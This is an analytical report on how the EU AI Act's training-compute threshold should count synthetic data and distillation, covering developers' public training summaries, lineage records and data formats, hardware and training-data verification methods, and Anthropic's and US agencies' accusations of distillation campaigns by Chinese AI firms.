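| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88 / 71 | 100 / 100 |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87 / 95 | 100 / not applicable |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83 / 86 | 60 / 0 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33 / 25 | 9 / 0 |

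An auditor should be careful with these scores. Hugging Face lost marks on SmolLM3 because it left out the field for teachers on the market and put the information in the next field, meant for teachers that aren't. That is a filing mistake, and a person reading the summary could still find the teacher. A high score is no proof of accuracy either. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, the graders assume that an answer is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. (The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, is where Blankvoort and Pandit work.)

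The number of summaries rose quickly once the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the count on 7 August. The lab complained that developers used vague wording, including about synthetic data, even though the template has explicit fields for it. It could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

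By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 80 summaries, and ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent were among the newly added developers. It also listed 46 models that, according to a preliminary analysis, needed a summary but for which the lab could find none. These included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A compliance rate can't be calculated from these numbers because one summary can cover several models and the lab keeps adding to the list.

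Missing summaries are part of a wider decline in openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored large developers out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the areas where companies disclosed least.

Even a published summary may leave basic questions unanswered. Maynard, who compared several developers' summaries on a personal blog, points out that Google answered only three of the six questions about data sources in its summary, and that a blank means "not stated" rather than "No".

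### Three developers' entries

OpenAI declares in section 2.5 of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it used synthetic data, and names three of its own models as teachers, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. It also uses "specialized internal and third-party models" for subjects, languages and tasks where data is scarce. OpenAI reports a total of more than 10 trillion text tokens but doesn't state how many are synthetic.

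This is one of the better entries from a leading developer. In the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, it scores 89 for transparency and 70 for usefulness, compared with 15 and 0 for Meta's Muse Spark. But the word "including" before the three names means the list may be incomplete. The entry also doesn't name the third-party models, although the template requires a name for any general-purpose model on the market. "GPT-5.6" is imprecise too, since the lab lists three separate models under that name, Luna, Terra and Sol. If they differ in size, they also differ in compute per token.

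OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) uses nearly the same wording, with GPT-5, "o-series models, and GPT-4 family models" as the teachers. The last two are groups of models. OpenAI dated this first version 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model went on the market and three days before enforcement began.

An auditor could not correct OpenAI's compute figures from these entries alone. The entries do establish that generation compute may belong in those figures, and they name specific models the auditor can ask about. OpenAI owns these teacher models, so it should be able to answer from its own hardware records.

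The Swiss summary for Apertus 1.5 is far more detailed overall. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026, version of 17 July) gives the text total as 17 trillion tokens, although ticking a box would have been enough. It names and links to the main datasets, explains how the institute filtered them, and points to the code. In section 2.5, however, the institute only ticks "Yes" and doesn't name a teacher. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation from August, still gives full marks for transparency on synthetic and other data. That score is hard to reconcile with the lab's own method, which requires the remaining fields to be filled in after a "Yes".

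The missing name may matter less for Apertus than it would for a closed model. The institute has published, or promised to publish, its datasets and preparation code, so an auditor could look for the synthetic portions directly. If those datasets are publicly accessible, the compute used to generate them also isn't counted in the cumulative figure.

The lab's overview scores the synthetic-data part of DeepSeek-V4's summary 56 for transparency and 58 for usefulness. DeepSeek (2026) also describes V4's data in a model card, which doesn't follow the Commission's template. The card lists public and licensed data for pre-training. According to the card, DeepSeek's research team constructs question-and-answer pairs for later training "manually or automatically", and a small portion may be based on user input. "Automatically" could mean that a model wrote them, but the card doesn't mention synthetic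 data or a teacher model.

The model did learn from teacher models, though. According to NVIDIA's model card for the larger version, V4-Pro, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for different subjects and then combined their abilities in one model through on-policy distillation. Section 2.5 expressly covers distillation, so the public summary should include this process even if the specialists wrote none of the training text.

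DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, while OpenAI's summary gives no equivalent number. If the specialists were the same size, scoring a trillion tokens of the student's text would take about $10^{23}$ FLOP, or 1 per cent of the EU threshold. The specialists' size and the token count are assumptions rather than DeepSeek's figures, so this estimate only indicates the scale. It suggests that leaving this compute out would make little difference to a figure near the threshold unless the distillation run was very long.

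DeepSeek's earlier statements show that a denial can be true but misleading. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces the company's statement that it trained the V3 base model only on web pages and e-books, "without incorporating any synthetic data". But DeepSeek acknowledged that those web pages included answers from OpenAI's models. Section 2.5 wouldn't require a developer to declare such text, since nobody created it on the developer's behalf.

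### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the title suggests. Developers whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, which include assessing and reducing that risk.

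In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, is a weaker source but gives more detail. It reports more than thirty recipients and two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at developers who had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had published no training summary.

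Training compute and distillation are not among the reported subjects. A developer could satisfy a request about its missing summary by publishing one as detailed as OpenAI's. The AI Office would then know the names of some teacher models but still have no token count.

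## Keeping and checking records of synthetic data

The token counts missing from public summaries have to come from the developer's own records. If the developer kept a lineage record while the teacher was running, an auditor can calculate the generation compute with a few multiplications. Otherwise, the auditor has to reconstruct the run from bills, cluster logs and any surviving text.

The European Commission (2025) expects developers to document the method, assumptions and uncertainties behind a compute estimate, but it doesn't prescribe a record for synthetic data. Erben and colleagues recommend documenting clusters, chip utilisation, training time and model architecture. They don't include the teacher model's tokens, presumably because they would exclude most of the compute used to generate those tokens from the estimate.

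### A sample record

The record below is for the hypothetical student with 30 billion parameters, whose developer kept 3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens that a teacher generated. The names, dates and hashes are made up.

```
generation run:       G-017, 3 March to 19 April 2026
teacher:              T-400, checkpoint 12 (SHA-256 of weights: 5e1c...)
run by:               the developer, on its own cluster (jobs 4120-4388)
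active parameters:    400 billion
prompt tokens read:   0.1 trillion
tokens generated:     15 trillion (T-400 tokenizer)
tokens kept:          3 trillion
selection:            5 answers per prompt, best one kept
                      (filter code: version 8d20...)
chip time:            11.2 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation
generation compute:   1.2e25 FLOP
access:               private, no public release to date
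hash of kept data:    SHA-256 root 91af...
hash of full pool:    SHA-256 root c07b...
used in:              S-30 pre-training, run P-3, 3 trillion tokens, one pass
```

The compute entry is twice the active parameters multiplied by all the tokens that the teacher read or generated.

The teacher entry should identify one set of weights, because a product name can cover models of several sizes and a company can replace the model behind a name without telling its customers. If another company ran the teacher, that company would have to supply either the number of active parameters or the total compute. If it supplies neither, the developer should enter an estimate.

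The record names the tokenizer because generation compute depends on the teacher's token count, which can differ from the student's for the same text.

The access entry is easy to get wrong because "publicly accessible" is a legal term that the Commission hasn't defined. IBM met a similar problem when it tried out a set of provenance standards. Answering accurately whether data was anonymised required knowledge of several legal definitions, so the company advised asking for the name of the tool used instead (IBM, *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards*, 2024). For the same reason, an engineer should record the web address, the upload date and any conditions on downloading, and leave the auditor to decide whether the dataset was public.

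SHA-256 is a standard function that turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, called a hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer who gives an auditor a dataset's hash in April therefore can't substitute another dataset in December without being caught. The auditor can't read any of the text from the hash alone.

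The sample record also includes a hash of the full pool, including the 12 trillion tokens that the developer rejected. At about four bytes per token, the pool takes up 60 terabytes, which costs very little to store compared with the cost of 11 million chip-hours. If the developer deletes the pool, the auditor's only evidence for the largest term in the calculation is the developer's own counters.

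### What the existing formats record

None of the four main public formats for describing data has a dedicated field for tokens generated, tokens discarded or generation compute. The more flexible ones let a developer add such fields.

PROV, from the web standards body W3C, is the most general. *PROV-DM* defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing or influencing a thing. Running a teacher would be an activity that used a set of prompts and generated a dataset, and training the student would be a second activity that used the dataset. PROV can be extended for particular fields, so a developer could add a token count to the first activity. But another developer might record token counts under a different name, and a regulator's software wouldn't recognise the two as equivalent.

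Croissant, a format for machine-learning datasets from the industry consortium MLCommons, builds on PROV. MLCommons (2026) announced that version 1.1 adds provenance that software can act on, for "complete data lineage". An example in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) attributes a set of labels to an agent called "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2". A developer can attach provenance to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, and so could record which of 17 teacher models produced each answer in a dataset.

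Croissant describes the files in a dataset, which do not include rejected samples. A developer could add the size of the original pool as a custom property, but MLCommons lets whoever reads the Croissant file decide how to interpret such properties. MLCommons makes checksums (hashes of the files) optional but strongly recommends them for datasets with version numbers. It advises against them for files that are still changing, so a developer who keeps adding synthetic text to one file would need to save a fixed copy and hash it before each training run.

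The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, designed its standards for a different purpose. When the alliance proposed them, CMSWire reported that they would help companies understand the source, history and rights of their data, and spend less time preparing and cleaning it. The standards include the data's original format and the method used to generate it, as the CDP Institute notes, but not how much data the method produced before filtering.

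A committee at OASIS, a standards organisation, is now developing these standards. According to OASIS's *Call for Participation*, Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and others proposed the committee with the aim of tracking data lineage down to individual tables and columns. The committee published a first draft on 7 May 2026 and took comments until 12 June, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026).

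SPDX began as a format for listing the components of a piece of software. Version 3.0, from 2024, added profiles for datasets and AI models. The dataset profile has fields for size, collection process, preprocessing and availability, and the AI profile covers training information and energy use. SPDX also has a standard way to state that a model was "trained on" a particular dataset, which the dataset-only formats lack.

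| Field | Data & Trust Alliance 1.0 | Croissant 1.1 | SPDX 3.0 | PROV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and version | Partly, under source and method | Yes, as an agent | In free text | Yes, as an agent |
| Tokens generated and discarded | No | Custom addition | No | Custom addition |
| Generation compute | No | Custom addition | No, but has energy use | Custom addition |
| Public or private | Partly | Partly | Yes, as availability | Custom addition |
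| Hash of the data | No | Yes, optional | Yes, optional | Custom addition |
| Training runs that used it | No | Custom addition | Yes, by model | Yes, as an activity |

A regulator probably doesn't need to invent a fifth format. It could publish agreed names and units for the missing fields, and developers could add them to Croissant or PROV files. Companies may cooperate because standards could save them time. During eight months of testing the alliance's standards, IBM found that the average time to clear a dataset for use fell by 58 per cent for third-party data and 62 per cent for its own data. IBM changed other tools and processes in the same months, so the standards can't account for the whole reduction.

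### Wrong and missing records

Even when a format has the right field, people may leave it blank or fill it in wrongly. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), for which Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets. They found that on popular hosting sites, over 70 per cent of the licences were missing and over 50 per cent of those present were wrong.

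Those figures are for licences, not teacher models, so an auditor can't use them as an error rate for synthetic data. Records of teacher models could plausibly be worse, because most people who upload a dataset know it should have a licence, while few rules have required them to name the model that generated it.

A later audit by the same group, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets and traced chains of datasets made from other datasets. Fewer than 33 per cent of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80 per cent of the source content in widely used ones carried non-commercial restrictions. Many restrictions had evidently dropped out of the records between the original source and the final dataset, and the name of a teacher model can be lost in the same way.

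Rewriting a dataset can erase the link to its source. Suppose the developer in the example uses a second model, with 30 billion parameters, to rephrase the 3 trillion tokens it kept. The hash changes completely, and nothing in the new file identifies the old one. The second model reads 3 trillion tokens and writes about as many, which takes $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. If the developer records only the model that wrote the final wording, the reported generation compute falls to 3 per cent of its true value. The new record has to include the hash of the earlier dataset so that an auditor can trace the data back to the first teacher.

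Merging creates the opposite risk, double counting. A developer might build a mathematics dataset and a coding dataset from the same pool of 15 trillion tokens, then train the student on both. If each dataset's record includes the pool's full $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, adding the two records counts that compute twice. The sample record therefore describes a generation run, not a finished dataset. Each dataset can list the runs it drew on, and the auditor counts each run once.

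When a developer buys synthetic data, the seller holds the records. The developer can ask in the contract for the teacher model's name and the number of discarded tokens, and preferably for an auditor's right to inspect the seller's logs. A request made years later is much less likely to succeed.

Public datasets with undocumented teachers matter less for the compute figure, because the EU rule excludes the compute that generated them. But a dataset that is now public may have been private when the developer trained on it, and an auditor may later mistake traces of the unnamed teacher in the student for evidence of private distillation. Recording when the developer downloaded the dataset, and from where, helps with both problems.

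### Checking the record against the hardware

A complete record can still be false. The easiest check is whether the developer used too little hardware for the work it describes, or far more than that work would need.

An auditor can work backwards from the claimed compute, dividing it by the chips' peak speed and their utilisation (the fraction of that speed they achieved). The result is the chip time, $N \cdot L$, or the number of chips times the seconds they ran. For $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on H100 chips, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 30 per cent utilisation,

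$$N \cdot L = \frac{1.2 \times 10^{25}}{(989 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.3} \approx 4.0 \times 10^{10}\ \text{chip-seconds},$$

or about 11.2 million chip-hours. That would occupy 10,000 chips for 47 days. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, renting them would cost about $22 million. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips alone could use nearly 8 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Work on this scale should appear in cloud bills, job logs and power records, and a developer who claims to have none of them has some explaining to do.

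At 10 per cent utilisation, the same work takes 34 million chip-hours. Numerical precision also affects the estimate. Chips typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but the Commission counts operations equally at any precision. A teacher running on 8-bit numbers might therefore need only 5.6 million chip-hours for the same reported FLOP, which is still nearly four times the 1.5 million that the student's own training would take at 50 per cent utilisation.

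Erben and colleagues recommend asking developers for both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate, then comparing them. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. If the developer in the example had recorded only the tokens it kept, the parameter-based estimate of generation would be $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the hardware-based estimate would be five times higher, a gap that an auditor should notice. But if the developer had kept more than half of the pool, leaving the rest out of its records would create a gap of less than twofold, which is within the ordinary disagreement between the methods.

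Erben and colleagues give a difference of more than tenfold as an example of an implausible mismatch. That is too lenient for synthetic data, because the fivefold gap above would pass even though it is enough to put the student on the wrong side of the $10^{25}$ threshold.

The comparison can also miss compute that both estimates leave out. Suppose the developer reports $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and supports the figure with logs from the student's training run. The two estimates will agree, because neither includes the compute the teacher used to generate synthetic data. To find that compute, the auditor needs the logs of every cluster the developer used in the relevant months, and an explanation for any cluster hours not spent on the training run.

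Cluster totals can't provide that explanation. Erben and colleagues point out that a hardware-based estimate captures all the work on a chip but can't separate it by purpose, and that current tools can't measure utilisation separately for several processes sharing one chip. They would accept averages instead of a log for each chip in very large clusters, where something fails about every half hour. For synthetic data, the most useful evidence is probably the job scheduler's history, which links a block of chip time to a named job and the person who started it. The sample record includes job numbers so that an auditor can look them up.

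If the job history shows that the developer ran the teacher for this dataset, the auditor can use the chip-hours to correct the generation figure. Unexplained chip-hours justify further questions but not a correction, since the developer could have used them to serve customers or run failed experiments.

### Cloud companies and whistleblowers

Many developers rent their chips from companies that keep their own billing records. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use these records to check what type of work a developer ran, and how much, without relying on what the developer reports.

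The amount of computation is fairly easy to bound, because a developer can't do more than its rented chips could perform in the time available. The type of computation is harder to establish for synthetic data generation than for training. A large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, so the hardware configuration is a clue. Developers can spread generation over smaller sites, and it resembles answering customers' questions. A cloud company that looks only for large training runs could therefore miss it.

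Erben and colleagues list other obstacles. A developer could split its work among several cloud companies, and a cloud company may belong to the same group as the developer. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign cooperation or a way to enforce its law abroad. They suggest a voluntary version, in which developers request their usage data from the cloud company and submit it as proof. This would help an honest developer whose own logs are incomplete, but would do little to catch a dishonest one.

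Whistleblowers can explain why a developer made a decision, which hardware records don't show. For example, job logs may show that a developer generated 12 trillion tokens and deleted them. An employee who worked on the project could say whether the tokens were rejected samples, which count toward the compute figure, or came from a failed experiment, which doesn't count. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. An auditor would still want supporting documents, since one employee may have seen only part of the project.

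Erben and colleagues also discuss estimating a model's training compute from its test scores, but this works poorly here because distillation weakens the link between the two. A surprisingly good small model might prompt an auditor to ask about a teacher, but the auditor can't tell from its scores how many tokens the teacher generated. Special hardware that logs its own work might one day solve this problem, but Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that the necessary technology was not yet available.

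### Proving which data went into a model

All of these checks concern how much computation took place. They don't show that the student was trained on the 3 trillion tokens in the record. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses that problem. It uses the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider that a particular body of data produced a particular set of weights.

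Applied to the example, a procedure along these lines would go as follows.

1. Before training, the developer divides the data into blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until a single number remains, called the root. The auditor receives the root, together with hashes of the training code and settings.
2. The developer commits to a random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. This stops it from searching afterwards for a seed that makes a false history fit.
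3. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the developer immediately sends its hash to the auditor.
4. After training, the auditor chooses some intervals at random. For each one, the developer hands over the checkpoints at both ends and the blocks of data in between, and the auditor checks them against the hashes.
5. The auditor loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on those blocks in the declared order, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
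6. The auditor confirms that the final checkpoint is the model that the developer released.

Suppose the student's training run has 1,000 intervals of 15 billion tokens each. Re-running ten of them takes 1 per cent of the original training compute, or about 15,000 H100-hours at 50 per cent utilisation. If the developer had given false data for a fifth of the intervals, the chance of picking at least one of them would be

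$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

If only 1 per cent of the intervals were false, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Random checks are therefore much better at finding large substitutions than small ones. This is tolerable when the purpose is to correct a compute figure, but a small batch can still matter if the developer selected it from an enormous pool. Developers often save their best synthetic data for the end of training, so the auditor should probably choose some late intervals to re-run instead of relying only on random selection.

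Choi and colleagues also use a test that needs less compute. A model briefly fits the text it has just trained on better than it fits other text, so its loss on a block should drop noticeably between the checkpoint before that block and the one after it. Checking for the drop takes only forward passes, and an auditor can do it on a small sample from every interval. If the developer listed a block but didn't train on it, the drop should be missing. Text the developer used but didn't list is harder to find because the auditor doesn't have it to test, so re-running the interval is the better check in that case. The experiments used small language models such as GPT-2, and the methods detected every attack known from earlier work on verifying training.

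Repeating a training run rarely produces identical weights, even when the developer has reported it honestly. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and different chips add them in different orders. The auditor therefore has to allow some difference between the re-run and the stored checkpoint, which leaves a dishonest developer some room to cheat.

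*Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) describes a software library that fixes the order of operations so that different kinds of chips produce identical results, down to the last bit. If two parties still disagree about a training run, a referee can find the first step where their results differ and recompute only a small part of the work. However, the developer has to use such a library from the start, and training may be slower.

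The procedure depends on the developer preparing before the audit. If a developer kept no checkpoints and hashed its data only after the auditor called, the hashes show only that the data hasn't changed since then. The AI Act's list of technical documentation doesn't require developers to make such commitments in advance.

### Proving who wrote the data

Even a perfect re-run can't identify the teacher. It shows that certain blocks of text produced certain weights, but the same text produces the same weights whether a person or a model wrote it. Suppose the developer in the example falsely attributes its 15 trillion tokens to a teacher with 40 billion active parameters instead of 400 billion. Every hash would still match and every re-run would still succeed, but the reported generation compute would fall to $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the cumulative total to $3.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, well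 under the EU threshold.

To check authorship, the auditor also has to re-run the teacher, which requires its weights, the original prompts, the sampling settings and the random seed for each answer. Given the same seed, the teacher should choose nearly the same tokens again, with occasional differences due to rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) introduces a test that compares each token with the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen, and tolerates those small differences. The test is meant to check that AI services run the model they advertise. With 300 tokens of output, it could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version of itself compressed to 4-bit numbers. Telling a 40-billion-parameter model from a 400-billion-parameter one should be easier still.

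Seeds could also help an auditor estimate how many samples were discarded. If the developer committed to its list of prompts beforehand, numbered every answer in order, and derived each seed from the answer's number, the kept answers would carry their original numbers, perhaps 4, 9, 11 and 17. The gaps would show roughly how many answers the developer rejected. The developer couldn't renumber the answers to hide the gaps, because a new number would mean a new seed, and the teacher would generate a different answer. This wouldn't reveal a second pool generated from undeclared prompts, so the auditor would still need the cluster logs.

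None of this works if the auditor can't access the teacher's weights. A developer who bought answers from a closed service can show the auditor its prompts, the answers and the invoice, but only the service's owner can run the model again or look up the original requests.

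## Evidence from the teacher model's provider

If another company runs the teacher, that company (called the provider in this section) has records that the student's developer lacks. It knows how many active parameters the teacher has, and its logs show how many tokens the teacher generated, including those in answers the developer later discarded. An auditor could use those two numbers to calculate the generation compute more reliably than from the student's finished dataset. However, the provider first has to identify who sent the requests, and it can't see what happened to the answers afterwards.

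### From suspicious traffic to a named company

For each request, a provider can log the account, time, network address, model version, prompt, answer and number of tokens. It also has the account's registration and payment details.

A single request is rarely enough to reveal distillation. In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells its model Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Many honest customers might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

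Volume alone can also mislead. The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so the traffic stands out only once the provider has linked the accounts. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. US security agencies also advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could plausibly need.

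The provider then has to identify the company behind the accounts. Anthropic says it relied on network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases on other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched metadata from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap. The links to specific employees are the strongest evidence, if they are correct, but Anthropic doesn't say what the metadata contained. A match with a roadmap is weaker evidence, since several companies may be preparing similar products.

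Resellers make it harder to attribute distillation traffic to a particular company. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that some accounts it had linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Estimates of total suspicious traffic are therefore probably more reliable than estimates of each company's share.

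### The missing last step

Even a perfect attribution shows only that a company collected the teacher's outputs. The company could have trained a model on them, but it could also have used them to test a model, write software or answer its own customers.

Anthropic's September cases include several of these uses. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own Kimi model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI, had over 3 million exchanges with Claude in ten days, most of them to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Xiaomi used Claude partly to judge the quality of answers.

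An auditor who treated every exchange as training data would overstate the generation compute. Under the Commission's rule, cleaned-up traces probably count if the developer trained the student on them, because Claude generated the new text. An answer to a customer counts only if the developer trained on it or discarded it while selecting training examples. It is less clear whether grading counts.

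The provider's logs can include direct evidence about the training run if the developer also used the teacher as a coding assistant. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. An auditor would want to see those conversations before the rest of the logs, because they might contain dataset names, code and training settings, much like the developer's internal records.

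Anthropic doesn't say whether it had evidence of that kind for the other companies. For instance, it says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning traces to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows which versions were involved, so an auditor should treat those three versions as leads to check against Alibaba's training records.

### Anthropic's figures

In February, Anthropic accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

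A letter about Alibaba followed in June. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), based on Reuters's reporting, says the letter accused Alibaba of the largest known attack of this kind on Anthropic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

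The September report covers seven companies. It gives these totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
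| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic gives no totals for the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax. It says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect the exchanges of the reseller's customers.

The totals can be misleading because they cover very different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The periods for Alibaba's June and September figures overlap by more than a month, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

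At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages one exchange per account about every 100 seconds, day and night, which is hard to explain as ordinary individual use. These figures don't show which Qwen model received the data. However, a Qwen version that Alibaba finished before May can't have used the exchanges from May to July, although it could have used earlier ones.

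### The advisory's dates

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Unlike Anthropic, the agencies list many specific teacher models from several providers, and they often name the student model too.

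Anyone can check these pairs against public release dates, because a student can't learn from a teacher that doesn't exist yet. (A developer could in theory get access before a public release, but the agencies don't allege that.) The DeepSeek entry fails this test as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 teachers came out after R1, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August.

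Later versions of the student models resolve part of the problem. DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May 2025, late enough to train on outputs from Claude 3.7 but too early for Grok 4 or GPT-5. It released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, so "V3" could include a model trained on outputs from every teacher on the list. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, well after the stated period ended in "mid-2025". Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies say or Sonnet 4.5 doesn't belong on the list.

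The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2 in late 2025. M2 came out in October and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim can't apply to the original M2, but it could apply to M2.1, which MiniMax released in December.

Other entries are consistent with model release dates. For example, the agencies date StepFun's use of GPT-5.2 to between late 2025 and early 2026, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, says the model was released in December 2025.

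The timing is plausible but tighter for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fortune (2026) was reporting reactions to Fable 5 on 10 June, and K3 was on sale by 27 July, when *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) listed its price. Those dates are less than seven weeks apart, which is enough time to fine-tune a model on new data but probably not to pre-train a large one.

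Anthropic's account doesn't confirm the K3 claim, though. Its September report says only one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it discusses Fable in the case of Zhipu, which tried to extract the model's cybersecurity abilities and gave up because of the safeguards. For Moonshot, Anthropic names only Opus models. The agencies may have had other evidence, but an auditor would need to see it.

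The most likely explanation for the date errors is careless summarising. The agencies seem to have grouped evidence about several versions, released over a year or more, under one product name. This would not undermine the broader accusation of distillation, but it would be a serious mistake in a compute audit, because an auditor correcting the figure for the original R1 would have to remove at least eight of the 12 teachers.

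The names are imprecise in other ways. The agencies list "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI never released a model with that name. The closest match is GPT-4.1 nano. In Moonshot's list, "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" appear as separate models, though the second was Google's nickname for the first.

### Replies and outside checks

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusation, according to a Reuters story carried by Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It hadn't responded to China's state-run Global Times in June either. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, in that newspaper's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian calls the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology, driven by anxiety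 about losing dominance, and says distillation is common across the industry.

Anthropic and the US agencies accept that last point, but it doesn't address the claim that Alibaba's operators used thousands of false accounts. It also doesn't help an auditor much, because generation compute counts toward the EU figure whether or not the developer had permission to use the teacher. DeepSeek's earlier explanation, that OpenAI outputs were already in its web data, is more relevant to compute but wouldn't account for requests sent directly to Claude.

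Outsiders can't check the exchange counts. SCSP labels them as allegations that the provider reported and nobody has independently verified. For a dating-app fraud in the same September report, Anthropic published web domains and a network address that other companies could look up in their own records. It published nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and in February it used the findings to argue for export controls on chips. The counts may still be accurate, but a regulator would have good reason to inspect a sample of the logs before relying on them.

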